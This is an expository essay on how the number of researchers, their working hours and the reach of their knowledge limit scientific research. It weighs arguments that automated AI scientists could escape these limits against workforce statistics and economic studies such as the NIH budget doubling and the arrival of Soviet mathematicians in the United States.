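# Limits on human scientific research: how many researchers there are, how long they can work and how far their knowledge reaches

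## What the three limits are and what is argued from them

Three human limits restrict how much scientific research a society can do. Only some people become researchers. Each has limited time, much of which goes to teaching, administration and sleep. Each can also learn only a small part of what others already know, so most scientists work inside one discipline and often in one specialty within it. In recent years, some people have argued from these limits that if artificial intelligence (AI) can do research, the volume of research might grow with the supply of computers instead of the supply of people. The argument concerns automated scientists, which are AI systems that carry out several stages of research, such as forming hypotheses, running analyses and writing up results, with little human help.

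### The argument in steps

1. Research effort is the number of researchers, times the hours each gives to research, times what an hour yields.
2. In humans each of these factors has a limit. Populations grow slowly and training takes years; people tire; nobody can read more than a fraction of science.
3. A program that does research escapes these limits. Its owner can copy it, run it day and night and supply it with the literature of every field.
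4. Research effort could therefore grow with computing power instead of population.
5. Extra effort of this kind would bring a large gain in knowledge.

The argument starts by writing yearly research effort as E = N × h × y, where N is the number of researchers, h is the hours each spends on research in a year and y is the yield of an hour. Doubling any one factor doubles E if the other two stay the same, but the factors affect one another. Longer hours may tire people and lower y, and a larger N may lead more people to pursue the same result. The formula shows which factors could raise E, but not by how much.

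The third step depends mostly on the ability to copy artificial researchers. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), training more human researchers takes years and is expensive, whereas an operator could probably run about 20 times as many instances of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks otherwise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI matches human researchers, current trends would multiply AI research capability by at least ten billion over ten years, even if computing power stopped growing. The same calculation puts the increase that research would need at 10,000-fold, including an extra factor of ten for the complications of physical experiments and capital. That factor of ten is an assumption. It presupposes that more thinking can make up for slow experiments, and where thinking cannot do so, no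 factor would be large enough.

Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states the whole argument clearly. King and his colleagues built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in its own laboratory. He argues that human limits have shaped how science is practised. Scientists write papers short enough for people to read, keep groups small enough for people to coordinate, and divide knowledge into disciplines because no one can master all of it. In his account, AI scientists would face none of these constraints. They are easier to copy and coordinate than people, they do not tire, and eventually millions of them could work in parallel. King asserts the human limits without measuring them, so the size of each remains an empirical question.

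He also makes the main objection to the fifth step: "Software scale does not imply experimental scale." Experiments need instruments, samples, energy and time, so a million programs producing hypotheses could simply create a queue of hypotheses waiting to be tested. King would therefore judge such science by how much reliable knowledge it produces per unit of time, cost and material.

This objection applies more to some fields than to others. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science can keep the entire workflow inside computation, including the decisive check on whether a result is right. Cell biologists still have to wait for processes in the cells they study.

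Human judgement could be a second bottleneck. Computation can run on many machines at once, but people must judge one thing at a time, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats this as a binding constraint on the rate of progress. If a person has to choose each question and approve each result, that person's hours still limit the research, however many copies of the AI are running. A model of AI development in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two quantities that the third step treats as one. Efficiency is the output that a unit of computing power produces on a task AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Extra copies add effort only on the tasks AI can do, so the limits on human researchers still apply to the rest.

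### Who counts as a researcher

Testing these steps requires a way to count research effort. For official statistics, statistical offices worldwide use the rules in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The manual defines research and experimental development (R&D) as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge or to devise new applications of it.

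A **researcher**, in these statistics, is a professional who conceives or creates new knowledge. The definition that Our World in Data publishes with its figures also covers professionals who conceive or create new products, processes and methods, people who manage such projects, and master's and doctoral students engaged in R&D. An engineer improving a battery for a car company can therefore count. **R&D personnel** are researchers plus the technicians and support staff who contribute directly to the work.

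Statisticians count both groups in two ways. The **headcount** is the number of individuals who contribute to R&D, whatever share of their time they give it. It can count a person twice if he or she works for two institutions. The **full-time equivalent (FTE)** divides the hours a person actually spends on R&D in a year by the hours that a full-time worker conventionally works. A full-time lecturer who spends 30% of working time on research is therefore one person in the headcount and 0.3 in FTE. Ten such lecturers make ten heads and three FTEs. For a whole institution the calculation is

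FTE = full-time R&D staff + (R&D hours of everyone else ÷ normal annual hours of one full-time worker).

Nobody can count as more than one FTE in a year, which matters for the argument about hours. A scientist who spends 70 hours a week on research is counted as 1.0, the same as a colleague who spends 40, so FTE figures don't show how hard researchers work.

The same units allow a rough estimate of how much a program would gain by running day and night. The OECD equates a tenth of a year's working time with about 20 working days, which implies a working year of about 200 days, or 1,600 hours at eight hours a day. A program that never stopped would run for 8,760 hours, about five and a half times as many. If each hour of its work yielded as much as a human hour, one copy would do the work of about five and a half full-time researchers. Any larger gain over a full-time researcher would have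 to come from more copies or a higher yield per hour. At the same yield as a human, one copy would do about 18 times as much research as the lecturer, who spends 480 hours a year on it.

### Fixed ceilings and institutional limits

Part of the gap between the lecturer and the program comes from the body's need for rest and part from a teaching timetable, and the two call for different treatment. Biology or population sets a fixed ceiling, which no budget or change of rules will lift soon. Examples are the length of a day, the need for sleep, reading speed and the number of people alive. Institutional limits, such as the number of paid doctoral places, visa rules, teaching loads and university promotion criteria, come from money, rules or habit.

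The case for automation is stronger when a limit is fixed, because there are few alternatives. An institutional limit always has other remedies. A government can fund more posts, or a university can relieve its best researchers of teaching, so automation has to be better than these options on cost and speed.

The number of researchers is mostly not limited by population. *How many people in the world do research and development?* cites UNESCO's figure of 7.8 million FTE researchers for 2013, roughly one person in a thousand. Population would be the limit only if nearly everyone able to do research were already doing it. The limit on hours is partly fixed and partly not, as the lecturer's case shows. The reach of one person's knowledge seems closest to a fixed limit, since learning takes time and the amount to learn keeps growing, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge.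 But this limit also depends partly on how research is organized, because departments and journals help to keep fields apart and teams can combine what their members know.

King's survey shows how easily an argument can shift from one kind of limit to the other. He explains that few scientists repeat others' experiments because such studies are hard to fund and publish, they can provoke hostility from the original authors, and careers reward novelty. He concludes that, under the current funding and career system, automation is the only feasible way to check substantially more of the literature. But every obstacle he lists except cost is a matter of rules and habits, and he concedes that the most direct solution would be for more scientists to do the checking. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* similarly argues that scientists seldom attempt risky problems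 whose hypotheses take a long time to confirm, because their incentives favour safe, incremental projects. A funder could change those incentives without AI.

A reasonable reply is that institutions can resist reform for decades, and a limit that nobody manages to lift is in practice fixed. Automation might get around it sooner. But automated science would have its own institutions, since somebody must pay for the computers and decide which questions they work on. King himself also warns that an AI trained on the scientific literature may reproduce its consensus even when that consensus is wrong.

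### Jones and Acemoglu on the production of ideas

Among economists, the sharpest disagreement about the fourth and fifth steps has been between Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Charles Jones of Stanford. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) compare their positions in *AI in Science*. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, by at most 0.55%, and GDP by at most 0.90%. In a thought experiment the same year, Jones considered a world in which AI does the work of innovators and the economy grows by perhaps 10% a year, and asked how much catastrophic risk such growth would justify.

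Agrawal and colleagues trace the gap to where each man lets AI enter the economy. Acemoglu looks at machines taking over tasks in the production of goods and services. He leaves out changes to the process of science, because he thinks large advances of that sort unlikely within ten years. Jones looks at the production of ideas, where machines could remove the limits that the number and quality of researchers place on growth. A simple equation, which Agrawal and colleagues take over from the economist Paul Romer, shows why this matters so much:

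Ȧ = ω × A × S

Here A is the stock of knowledge, Ȧ is the amount added to it per year, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. Dividing by A shows that knowledge grows at the rate ω × S. Under this equation, a lasting rise in S or ω raises the growth rate of knowledge in every later year, whereas a one-time saving in the production of goods raises the level of output once.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, since Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years and Jones's 10% has no date. Jones has also shifted his position and now stresses that, in most production, the slowest step holds back the rest. He calls such steps weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and that growth accelerates only after automation has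 removed the vast majority of weak links. Agrawal and colleagues report that a model he built with Christopher Tonetti puts output just 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40.

This caution rests on the arithmetic of weak links. If a task that accounts for a share s of the economy becomes unlimited and free, output rises only to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. Jones gives the example of software in slides prepared at Stanford (2026). Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2% richer. All cognitive labour is about a third of GDP, so automating it without limit would add 50%.

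These figures describe national income, and research could expand enormously while income barely grew for years. But Jones and Tonetti put weak links into the production of ideas as well. If research followed the same rule and reasoning made up half of it, unlimited free reasoning would only double its output. The builders of AI expect far more. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues discount such forecasts somewhat, because optimism helps these companies raise money. Their own position is between those of the two economists. They say AI already changes how scientists search for ideas and designs, and they assume, without trying to prove it, that human judgement will stay indispensable for perhaps ten years. All these people disagree mainly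 about how much of research will still need human judgement or a physical laboratory, and for how long.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers every step of the argument. Counts show how many people do research and where, though many poorer countries survey irregularly and some leave out business, according to the notes to the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Indicator 9.5.2* (2023). Time surveys and diaries show how researchers spend their hours, but they depend on honest recall and on what people regard as work. Records of papers and patents can show how specialisation changes over decades, but only for published or patented research. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the supply of researchers or their hours for only some people, can separate cause from coincidence, at least for the people and fields affected. Trials of automated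 researchers show what particular systems can do on particular tasks, but the results soon go out of date. Growth models link research effort to knowledge and income over the long run, but their results depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest.

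## How many researchers there are, from workforce statistics

The latest United Nations (UN) figures imply that the world had about 12 million full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers in 2023, or roughly one for every 670 people. UNESCO, the UN agency that compiles these statistics, had counted 7.8 million for 2013. Its 2021 science report gave 8.8 million for 2018, according to the news outlet Science|Business, up 13.7% in four years, or 3.3% a year. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* gives the number of researchers per million inhabitants instead of totals: 1,141 in 2015 and 1,486 in 2023. Multiplying these by the world's population gives about 8.5 million researchers in 2015 and 12.0 million in 2023. The UN estimates that the number of researchers grew by 4.4% a year over that period.

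The older and newer counts do not form one series. If the 8.8 million researchers in 2018 were 13.7% more than in 2014, there were 7.7 million in 2014, slightly fewer than UNESCO had counted for 2013. The UN's densities and growth rate imply about 9.7 million for 2018, a tenth more than UNESCO published at the time. UNESCO has probably revised earlier years as countries reported late or corrected their returns. Joining the old count for 2018 to the new one for 2023 gives growth of 6.4% a year, which is far too high.

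About half of the 3.5 million researchers added between 2015 and 2023 work in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. The number there grew by 5.7% a year, compared with 2.9% in Europe and Northern America, and each region now has about 41% of the world's researchers. China accounts for much of this growth. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023), China's science ministry counted 3.247 million full-time-equivalent R&D personnel in 2012 and 6.354 million in 2022. China's population grew by only about 4% in that decade, so nearly all of the increase came from a larger share of people working in R&D, and population size can't have been what kept the number low before.

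### How UNESCO collects the figures and fills the gaps

Every year the UNESCO Institute for Statistics sends a questionnaire to about 125 countries, usually to the science ministry or statistical office. It takes figures for about 65 other countries from the OECD, the EU's statistical office and a network that covers the Americas, Spain and Portugal. The national offices survey the organisations that do research. Our World in Data explains that a few large organisations usually dominate a country's R&D, so the offices keep registers of those known to do it and look for new or occasional ones. They can easily miss a small firm that does development work occasionally.

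The institute publishes no estimate for a country that fails to report, but it needs a number for every country to compute regional and world totals. It first interpolates or extrapolates from other years. If a country has only a headcount, the institute estimates FTE from that. For a country with no data at all, it uses the unweighted average of the region. Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia had no usable figures for 2014–2018 or the five years before, according to *How many people in the world do research and development?*. Under the last rule, the institute would assign Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, an average in which the Seychelles counts as much as South Africa. This could distort the figure for sub-Saharan Africa, but it hardly affects the world total. An error of 100 researchers per million in a country of Nigeria's size is about 20,000 people, or 0.2% of the world's researchers.

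*How many people in the world do research and development?* also says that the 7.8 million covers only the G20 countries and is therefore surely an undercount. That is hard to reconcile with a procedure that requests data from about 190 countries and estimates whatever is missing. Even if the figure did cover only the G20, including all other countries would raise it by only about 13%, since UNESCO's 2021 report put the G20's share of the world's researchers at 88.8%.

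### How definitions change the total

The choice of whom to count makes a much larger difference. Ayan, Haak and Ginther applied several definitions to the same countries in *How many researchers are there in the world?* (2021) and published a revised version, *How many people in the world do research and development?*, in 2023. Their totals differ by a factor of more than ten depending on the definition.

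| Who counts | World total, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|
| Researchers, in FTE, mostly from employer surveys | 8.4 million |
| All R&D personnel, in FTE, mostly from employer surveys | 14.3 million |
| All R&D personnel, in FTE, extrapolated from a US survey of individuals | 23.2 million |
| The same, as a headcount | 35.0 million |
| People with R&D as their first or second work activity, as a headcount | 97 million |

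The analysis began with 105 countries that had data on R&D spending, doctoral education and research staff for at least one year between 2014 and 2018. These countries had 14.3 million FTE R&D personnel. This is more than UNESCO's count of 8.8 million researchers, mainly because it includes technicians and support staff. The same data include about 8.4 million researchers, which roughly agrees with UNESCO's count.

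The authors suspected that employers overlook much of the research their staff do, so they used a survey of individuals. In 2017 the US Census Bureau asked college graduates whether they spent at least 10% of their working time on basic research, applied research or development, and what their primary and secondary work activities were. The authors gave each group of respondents a weight to convert the answers into full-time equivalents (FTE).

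| US graduates | People | Weight | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D is the main activity, full-time job | 2.99 million | 1 | 2.99 million |
| R&D is the main activity, part-time job | 0.44 million | 0.5 | 0.22 million |
| R&D is the second activity, full-time job | 5.12 million | 0.25 | 1.28 million |
| R&D is the second activity, part-time job | 0.94 million | 0.1 | 0.09 million |
| Some R&D, but neither first nor second, full-time job | 10.08 million | 0.1 | 1.01 million |
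| Some R&D, but neither first nor second, part-time job | 1.20 million | 0.05 | 0.06 million |
| Total | 20.77 million | | 5.65 million |

The total of 5.65 million is 2.6 times the 2.16 million FTE that the authors take as the official figure for the United States. Much of this gap depends on the weights, which the authors assigned without measuring anyone's time. They gave a weight of 1 to full-time employees whose main activity is R&D, which assumes that these people do nothing else. If they spent 60% of their time on R&D, they would come to 1.9 million FTE, slightly below the official figure, and the whole excess would come from people who do research as a secondary activity.

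Some of these people may also define research more loosely than statisticians do. The international definition requires work that is novel and uncertain in its outcome. Among graduates who named R&D as their main activity, 12% were general managers and 7% were in an occupational group made up of writers, editors, historians and public relations staff. Only 12% held a doctorate, and 59% had no degree above a bachelor's. Many were no doubt engineers and programmers doing real development work, but self-reported data can't distinguish them from people who counted other work as R&D.

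The official American figure also has weaknesses. Ayan and colleagues explain that UNESCO's numbers for the United States are extrapolated from data that the National Science Foundation gave the OECD about 20 years earlier. The government baseline used federal scientists and engineers whose main work was R&D. The foundation estimated the baseline for universities and non-profit bodies from a survey of people with doctorates, so it can easily miss university researchers without one. UNESCO's data also lacked a current all-sector US total, which Ayan and colleagues filled in with ratios from the same survey of graduates. The two American figures they compare are therefore not fully independent.

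To estimate a world total, they applied the US ratio of R&D workers (people whose main activity is R&D) to college graduates to the other countries. This in effect assumes that graduates everywhere are about as likely to do R&D as American graduates. The adjustment raised the total by 62%, to 23.2 million FTE. It adds 20% in the European Union and its close neighbours but triples the figure for Latin America, which has many graduates but few recorded research staff. Latin American employers may well overlook some research, but it is at least as likely that graduates there seldom find research jobs, in which case the method overestimates the number of researchers.

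The authors then used each country's ratio of FTE to headcount to convert 23.2 million FTE into 35 million people. Including people with R&D as a second activity raised the total to 97 million. In the published article, but not in the draft, the authors concede that these are "heroic assumptions" and that the totals are probably too high. The 97 million also includes many people who do little research. At the authors' own weights, the extra 62 million people would add about 14 million FTE, bringing their broadest estimate to about 37 million FTE, 2.6 times the employers' figure. At a growth rate of 4.4% a year, the research workforce would take about 22 years to grow 2.6-fold.

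In the paper's comparison of countries, a country with 1% more R&D personnel per adult had about 0.9% to 1% more patent applications and about 0.85% more publications. Once the equations included staff, total R&D spending explained nothing further. This seems to support the idea that the number of people matters most, but staff and spending are so closely correlated (0.9) that their effects are hard to separate. A comparison of countries at one time also can't show what would happen if one of them hired more researchers.

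### Researchers per million inhabitants

Counting researchers per million inhabitants makes it possible to compare countries of different sizes. Denmark's figure rose from 7,069 in 2013 to 8,501 in 2023, according to Statistics Denmark's *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* (2025). The regional figures below come from the UN. The figures for Korea, China, India and North America are rough calculations from other statistics.

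| Country or region | FTE researchers per million | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 8,501 | 2023 |
| South Korea | more than 6,000 | 2024 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 4,864 | 2023 |
| Europe and Northern America | 4,358 | 2023 |
| United States and Canada | about 4,300 | 2014–2018 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 2,100 | 2023 |
| China | about 1,900 | 2022 |
| World | 1,486 | 2023 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 1,200 | 2023 |
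| Latin America and the Caribbean | 668 | 2023 |
| India | at most about 520 | 2023 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 353 | 2023 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 88 | 2023 |

The Korean figure is a lower bound. Korea is one of five countries where R&D personnel exceed 2% of employment, according to the OECD, and researchers make up at least 55% of R&D personnel in every OECD country. Slightly more than half of Koreans have jobs, so Korea must have at least 6,000 researchers per million people. India's figure is an upper bound. About two thirds of Central and Southern Asia's people live in India, so even if every researcher in the region worked there, India would have only about 520 per million. The North American figure comes from the data that Ayan, Haak and Ginther used, so it uses the old baseline for the United States.

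Some differences between countries are partly due to classification. On average, researchers make up 68% of R&D personnel in the OECD and EU countries, but the share is 88% in Sweden and only 42% in China. China may employ more technicians per researcher, or its statisticians may define "researcher" more strictly. If the share in China were 68%, the same workforce would include about 3,100 researchers per million people instead of 1,900. The order at the top is uncertain for the same reason. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2025) ranks Denmark third in the world for researchers per million, and WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025) rank Sweden first. Yet Denmark is among the five countries above 2% for all R&D personnel, and Sweden is not.

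No country's figures show a clear limit on the share of workers who can be researchers. In the average OECD country, researchers rose from 0.8% of employment in 2015 to 1.1% in 2024. In Denmark, the number of researchers per worker fell by 4% between 2016 and 2020 and then rose by 14% in three years, far too quickly for a change in Danes' abilities to explain it.

Rich countries also have many technically trained people who are not researchers. Professionals in science, engineering and information technology make up about 7% of employment across OECD and EU countries. The share in information technology alone grew from 2.0% to 3.1% between 2017 and 2024, a larger rise in percentage points than the researcher share had in nine years. Some of these people do R&D, and many of the others would make poor researchers or would not want the job. But employers who wanted more researchers could try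 to hire from this group. The group is much smaller in India, at under 2% of employment.

Women are another large source of potential researchers. They made up 31.4% of the world's researchers by headcount in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division. If as many women as men did research, there would be 37% more researchers. Preferences may explain part of the gap, but customs and institutions probably matter too, because the share of women varies widely by region, from 23.8% in Eastern Asia to 46.8% in Central Asia.

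R&D spending seems to explain much, but not all, of the gap in researcher density between rich and poor regions. Sub-Saharan Africa spends about 0.38% of its GDP on R&D, against 2.55% in Europe and Northern America. In Northern Africa and Western Asia, spending rose from 0.80% to 1.08% of GDP between 2015 and 2023, while researcher density rose by half. But in Latin America, density rose by more than a fifth even though spending fell from 0.66% to 0.57% of GDP.

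### If the whole world matched Denmark

Denmark's density gives a rough idea of how far the number of human researchers could rise. A world of 8.2 billion people with 8,500 researchers per million would have

8,500 × 8,200 ≈ 70 million researchers.

Seventy million is about eight times UNESCO's count for 2018 and just under six times the 12 million of 2023. A number growing at a constant annual rate g multiplies by a factor R in ln R ÷ ln(1 + g) years. Growing at 3.3% a year from 2018, the number of researchers would reach 70 million in about 64 years, in 2082. Growing at 4.4% a year from 2023, it would get there in about 41 years, in 2064. Switching to the revised statistics is enough to bring the date forward by 18 years, so any single projected date is unreliable.

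Both calculations hold the population at 8.2 billion, although part of the past growth in researchers came from population growth. The number of researchers per million people rose by only 3.4% a year between 2015 and 2023. At that rate, it would take about 53 years to rise from 1,486 to Denmark's 8,500, reaching that level around 2076. The world would probably have more than 70 million researchers by then, because its population would be larger.

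The example also assumes that every country could educate people as Denmark does and would pay for the posts. In Europe and Northern America, R&D spending per researcher is about six times GDP per head. If that ratio held everywhere, a world with Denmark's density of researchers would spend about 5% of its GDP on R&D, compared with 1.92% in 2023. Governments and firms could in principle spend that much. This rough estimate leaves out any pay rises needed to attract so many people, and it assumes that the new researchers would be as good as the present ones.

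Denmark is not an upper limit either, since Sweden has a higher density and Denmark's own is still rising. But even this ambitious expansion is only a sixfold increase over four or five decades, whereas *From AGI to ASI* forecasts a twentyfold increase in artificial researchers within weeks. The comparison is loose, because the sixfold figure extrapolates measured growth and the twentyfold figure is a forecast about machines that do not yet exist. Still, no plausible error in the workforce statistics would close such a large gap in speed. The case for automation on this point depends much more on how slowly the human workforce grows than on how large it could eventually become.

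### Doctorates and university enrolment

Part of this slowness comes from training. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) reports 53,000 new doctorates in science and engineering in China in 2022 and 45,000 in the United States in 2023, far more than in any other country. American universities depend heavily on students from abroad. People on temporary visas earned 38% of US doctorates in these fields in 2024, including 61% in computer and information sciences and 54% in engineering. About three quarters of graduates on temporary visas are still in the United States five years later, and about two thirds after ten. In 2023, 46% of US science and engineering workers with doctorates were foreign-born.

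Visa rules and the appeal of other countries can change the American research workforce within a few years. Foreign enrolment in science and engineering at US institutions fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, mostly because fewer master's students enrolled. Across all fields, the number of foreign students in the United States had already fallen by 3% between 2017 and 2023, while it rose by 85% in Canada and by 72% in the United Kingdom. The effect on the world total is smaller, because students who go to another country still become researchers unless they give up research or their training is much worse.

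Doctorates are a narrow measure of supply, because most people who do R&D in business do not have one. The wider pool is everyone with a higher education, and R&D personnel are only about 2% of it, according to *How many people in the world do research and development?*. This pool is growing quickly. UNESCO counted about 100 million students in higher education in 2000 and 269 million in 2024, as reprinted in Ethical Marketing News' *Number of students in higher education more than doubled in 20 years*. The number of students grew by 4.2% a year, close to the growth in researchers.

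The research workforce could grow by 4.4% a year if about 1% of the people leaving higher education became researchers. If a research career lasts 35 years, a workforce of 12 million needs new entrants equal to about 5.5% of its size, or 660,000 FTE a year, to grow at that rate. If students spend four years in higher education on average, about 67 million people leave it every year. Many of the other 99% lack the ability or the wish to do research, but unless fewer than 1% of students are suitable, the number of posts and the pay must limit recruitment more than the supply of educated people does.

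Higher enrolment in higher education could not by itself bring the world to Denmark's density of researchers. In 2024 enrolment equalled 43% of the usual age group worldwide and 80% in Western Europe and Northern America, so raising the worldwide figure to 80% would not quite double the number of students. The share of adults with degrees would eventually rise by more than that, because most of today's adults grew up when fewer people studied. A larger fraction of graduates would probably still have to go into research, which depends on how many research posts there are.

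### Ageing and falling births

Nearly everyone who will start a research career before 2045 is already alive, so births to date largely determine how many people research can recruit from until then. In China, where the research workforce has grown fastest, births fell from about 20 million a year in the early 1990s to about 9 million in 2023. If the same share of each birth cohort went into research, the number of new researchers each year would fall by more than half by the middle of the century.

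The share could rise, however. China's 53,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering amount to about one for every 380 people born in each year of the early 1990s. To award as many to people born in 2023, its universities would need to train about one in 170. The United States already trains its own citizens and permanent residents at about that rate, since roughly 28,000 of them earn such doctorates each year, from about 4.5 million people of each age. For several decades, therefore, smaller cohorts would not force China to train fewer scientists. They would make further growth harder, because China would have to find each additional researcher in a smaller group, and other employers also want the ablest people in it.

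Retirements will add to the difficulty as the workforce ages. If a workforce has grown steadily by 4.4% a year and careers last 35 years, most people in it are fairly young and only about 1.2% retire each year. If growth stops, the large recent cohorts grow old and the retirement rate rises towards 2.9%, so employers need more than twice as many recruits just to replace the people who leave. China, which almost doubled its R&D personnel in the past decade, may face this within a generation.

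The number of young people is still rising in sub-Saharan Africa, the region that trains the fewest of them for research. Enrolment in higher education there is 9% of the age group. The region has 88 researchers per million people. Raising that to the present world average would add about 1.7 million researchers at its current population, equal to 14% of the world total, and considerably more as the population grows.

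## What happens when the supply of researchers changes

The workforce statistics do not show how much more research a larger workforce would produce. Extra funding might raise the pay of existing researchers without adding many new ones. New researchers might also be less able than existing ones, or take posts from them. Economists have studied these possibilities using sudden changes in budgets and migration, and records of who becomes an inventor or scientist.

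How a larger budget divides between extra people and higher pay depends on the **supply elasticity**, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when their pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is e, a 1% pay rise attracts e% more researchers and raises the total wage bill by about (1 + e)%. The share of the extra money that buys extra people is therefore

e ÷ (1 + e).

At an elasticity of 0.5, a third of the extra money goes to hiring more researchers and the rest goes to higher pay. At an elasticity of 2, two thirds goes to hiring more researchers.

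### Federal spending and scientists' pay

Salaries make up most R&D spending, so this division matters a lot. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used pay data from a large survey of American households and found that government R&D spending significantly raised scientists' pay. The effect was particularly strong in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rises. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

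Goolsbee describes the supply of R&D workers as quite inelastic. He concludes that conventional estimates of the effects of R&D policy may be 30% to 50% too high, because part of the money goes into higher wages. If so, when the conventional method shows a 10% increase in research, the true increase would be between 6.7% and 7.7%, with higher pay making up the rest. If all R&D spending went on salaries, the elasticity of supply would be roughly 2 to 3.3, which is higher than the word "inelastic" suggests, and at least two thirds of the extra money would still buy more research.

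However, some of the extra work would replace private research. When federal projects push up the pay of electrical engineers, computer makers without federal money must also pay more, and some will hire fewer engineers. The country's total number of researchers therefore rises by less than the number working on federal projects.

The supply of scientists should respond more over a decade than over a year or two, because training a scientist takes years. Whether it does depends partly on universities. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that American policy subsidised employers' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them.

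### The doubling of the NIH budget

Universities did respond when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. They built laboratories and took on more doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary posts after their doctorates. Congress then kept the budget roughly constant while inflation reduced its value, but the people who had joined during the boom still needed grants. Applications for NIH research grants nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006, and the share that succeeded fell from about three in ten in 2003 to about one in five in 2006.

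Young scientists suffered most, because they had to compete with established laboratories for fewer awards. By the mid-2000s, scientists with a PhD were about 42 on average when they won their first major independent grant, compared with about 36 in 1980. Much of this delay had built up before 1998, so the budget cycle did not cause all of it. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the episode in 2009 and saw it as a warning against raising research budgets quickly and then letting them stagnate.

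The doubling also suggests that the supply of researchers can change a lot within five to ten years. Applications grew faster than the number of researchers, because scientists who expect to be rejected apply more often. But biomedicine clearly attracted more researchers than it could later fund, and after 2003 it ran short of money for grants and permanent posts.

### Mathematicians and chemists from abroad

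Migration can change the supply of researchers much faster than training can. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. About 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2012). *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) used their arrival as a natural experiment.

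The Soviet authorities had kept their mathematicians apart from the West for decades. They opened letters from abroad and required special permission to publish outside the country. As a result, the two communities had specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, American mathematicians published about three times as many papers overall as Soviet mathematicians, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet system to fall, so Americans had not chosen their subjects with Soviet competition in mind. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans in subjects where many Soviets worked with Americans in subjects where few did.

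American mathematicians whose work overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive after 1992. They were less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' students went on to produce more than other students at the same institutions, but students of American advisers in the overlapping subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained. Overall, the output of American mathematicians fell well below the level expected from their earlier careers, and the papers of the émigrés in the United States roughly made up the difference.

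Borjas and Doran attribute the losses to limits on funding, faculty posts and readers' attention. A department that hires a distinguished émigré has one fewer post for a young American. Mathematicians also compete across borders for space in journals, because those who stayed in Russia began to publish in the West as well. Borjas and Doran compared countries that received many émigrés with countries that received few, and found that competition for jobs and for journal space both mattered.

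The limit on journal space also weakens their conclusion about total output. If journals print a roughly fixed number of papers, the count cannot rise much even when mathematicians discover more. Better papers might replace worse ones, and the count would not show the improvement.

By contrast, American inventors patented more in the fields of the Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, used U.S. patent records for 166 classes of invention to compare the émigrés' chemical fields with those of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The increase lasted into the 1950s, according to the NBER's summary, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

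Chemists might have been more likely to reach the United States if their fields were already growing there, which would make the comparison exaggerate their effect. Moser and colleagues addressed this by using the fields of all the chemists whom the Nazis dismissed, whether or not they went to America, because German politics, not American demand, determined the dismissals. They again found a substantial increase. This method cannot rule out that Americans moved into the émigrés' fields from the comparison fields, in which case chemistry as a whole gained less than 31%.

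In both studies, established American researchers did not become more productive. The increase in chemical patents came from new researchers who entered the émigrés' fields. Chemistry had room for them because firms could open laboratories and the patent office has no quota. Academic mathematics had a roughly fixed number of posts, so newcomers mostly replaced other mathematicians. Some of the contrast may also come from the measures, because the number of patents can grow more easily than the number of articles in leading journals.

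Studies of scientists who left or died also suggest that star scientists benefit only the people who work closely with them. Borjas and Doran cite Waldinger's finding that doctoral students in Germany suffered when leading scientists left under the Nazis, while the colleagues who stayed behind had no measurable losses. They also cite Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), who found that the co-authors of star scientists produced much less after the star died.

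How much automated mathematicians could contribute depends partly on what caused the losses after 1992. Software needs no faculty post, so a shortage of posts would not limit a million copies of a program. But if the losses came from competition for readers' attention, the copies would compete for it just as the émigrés did.

### Talent that never reaches research

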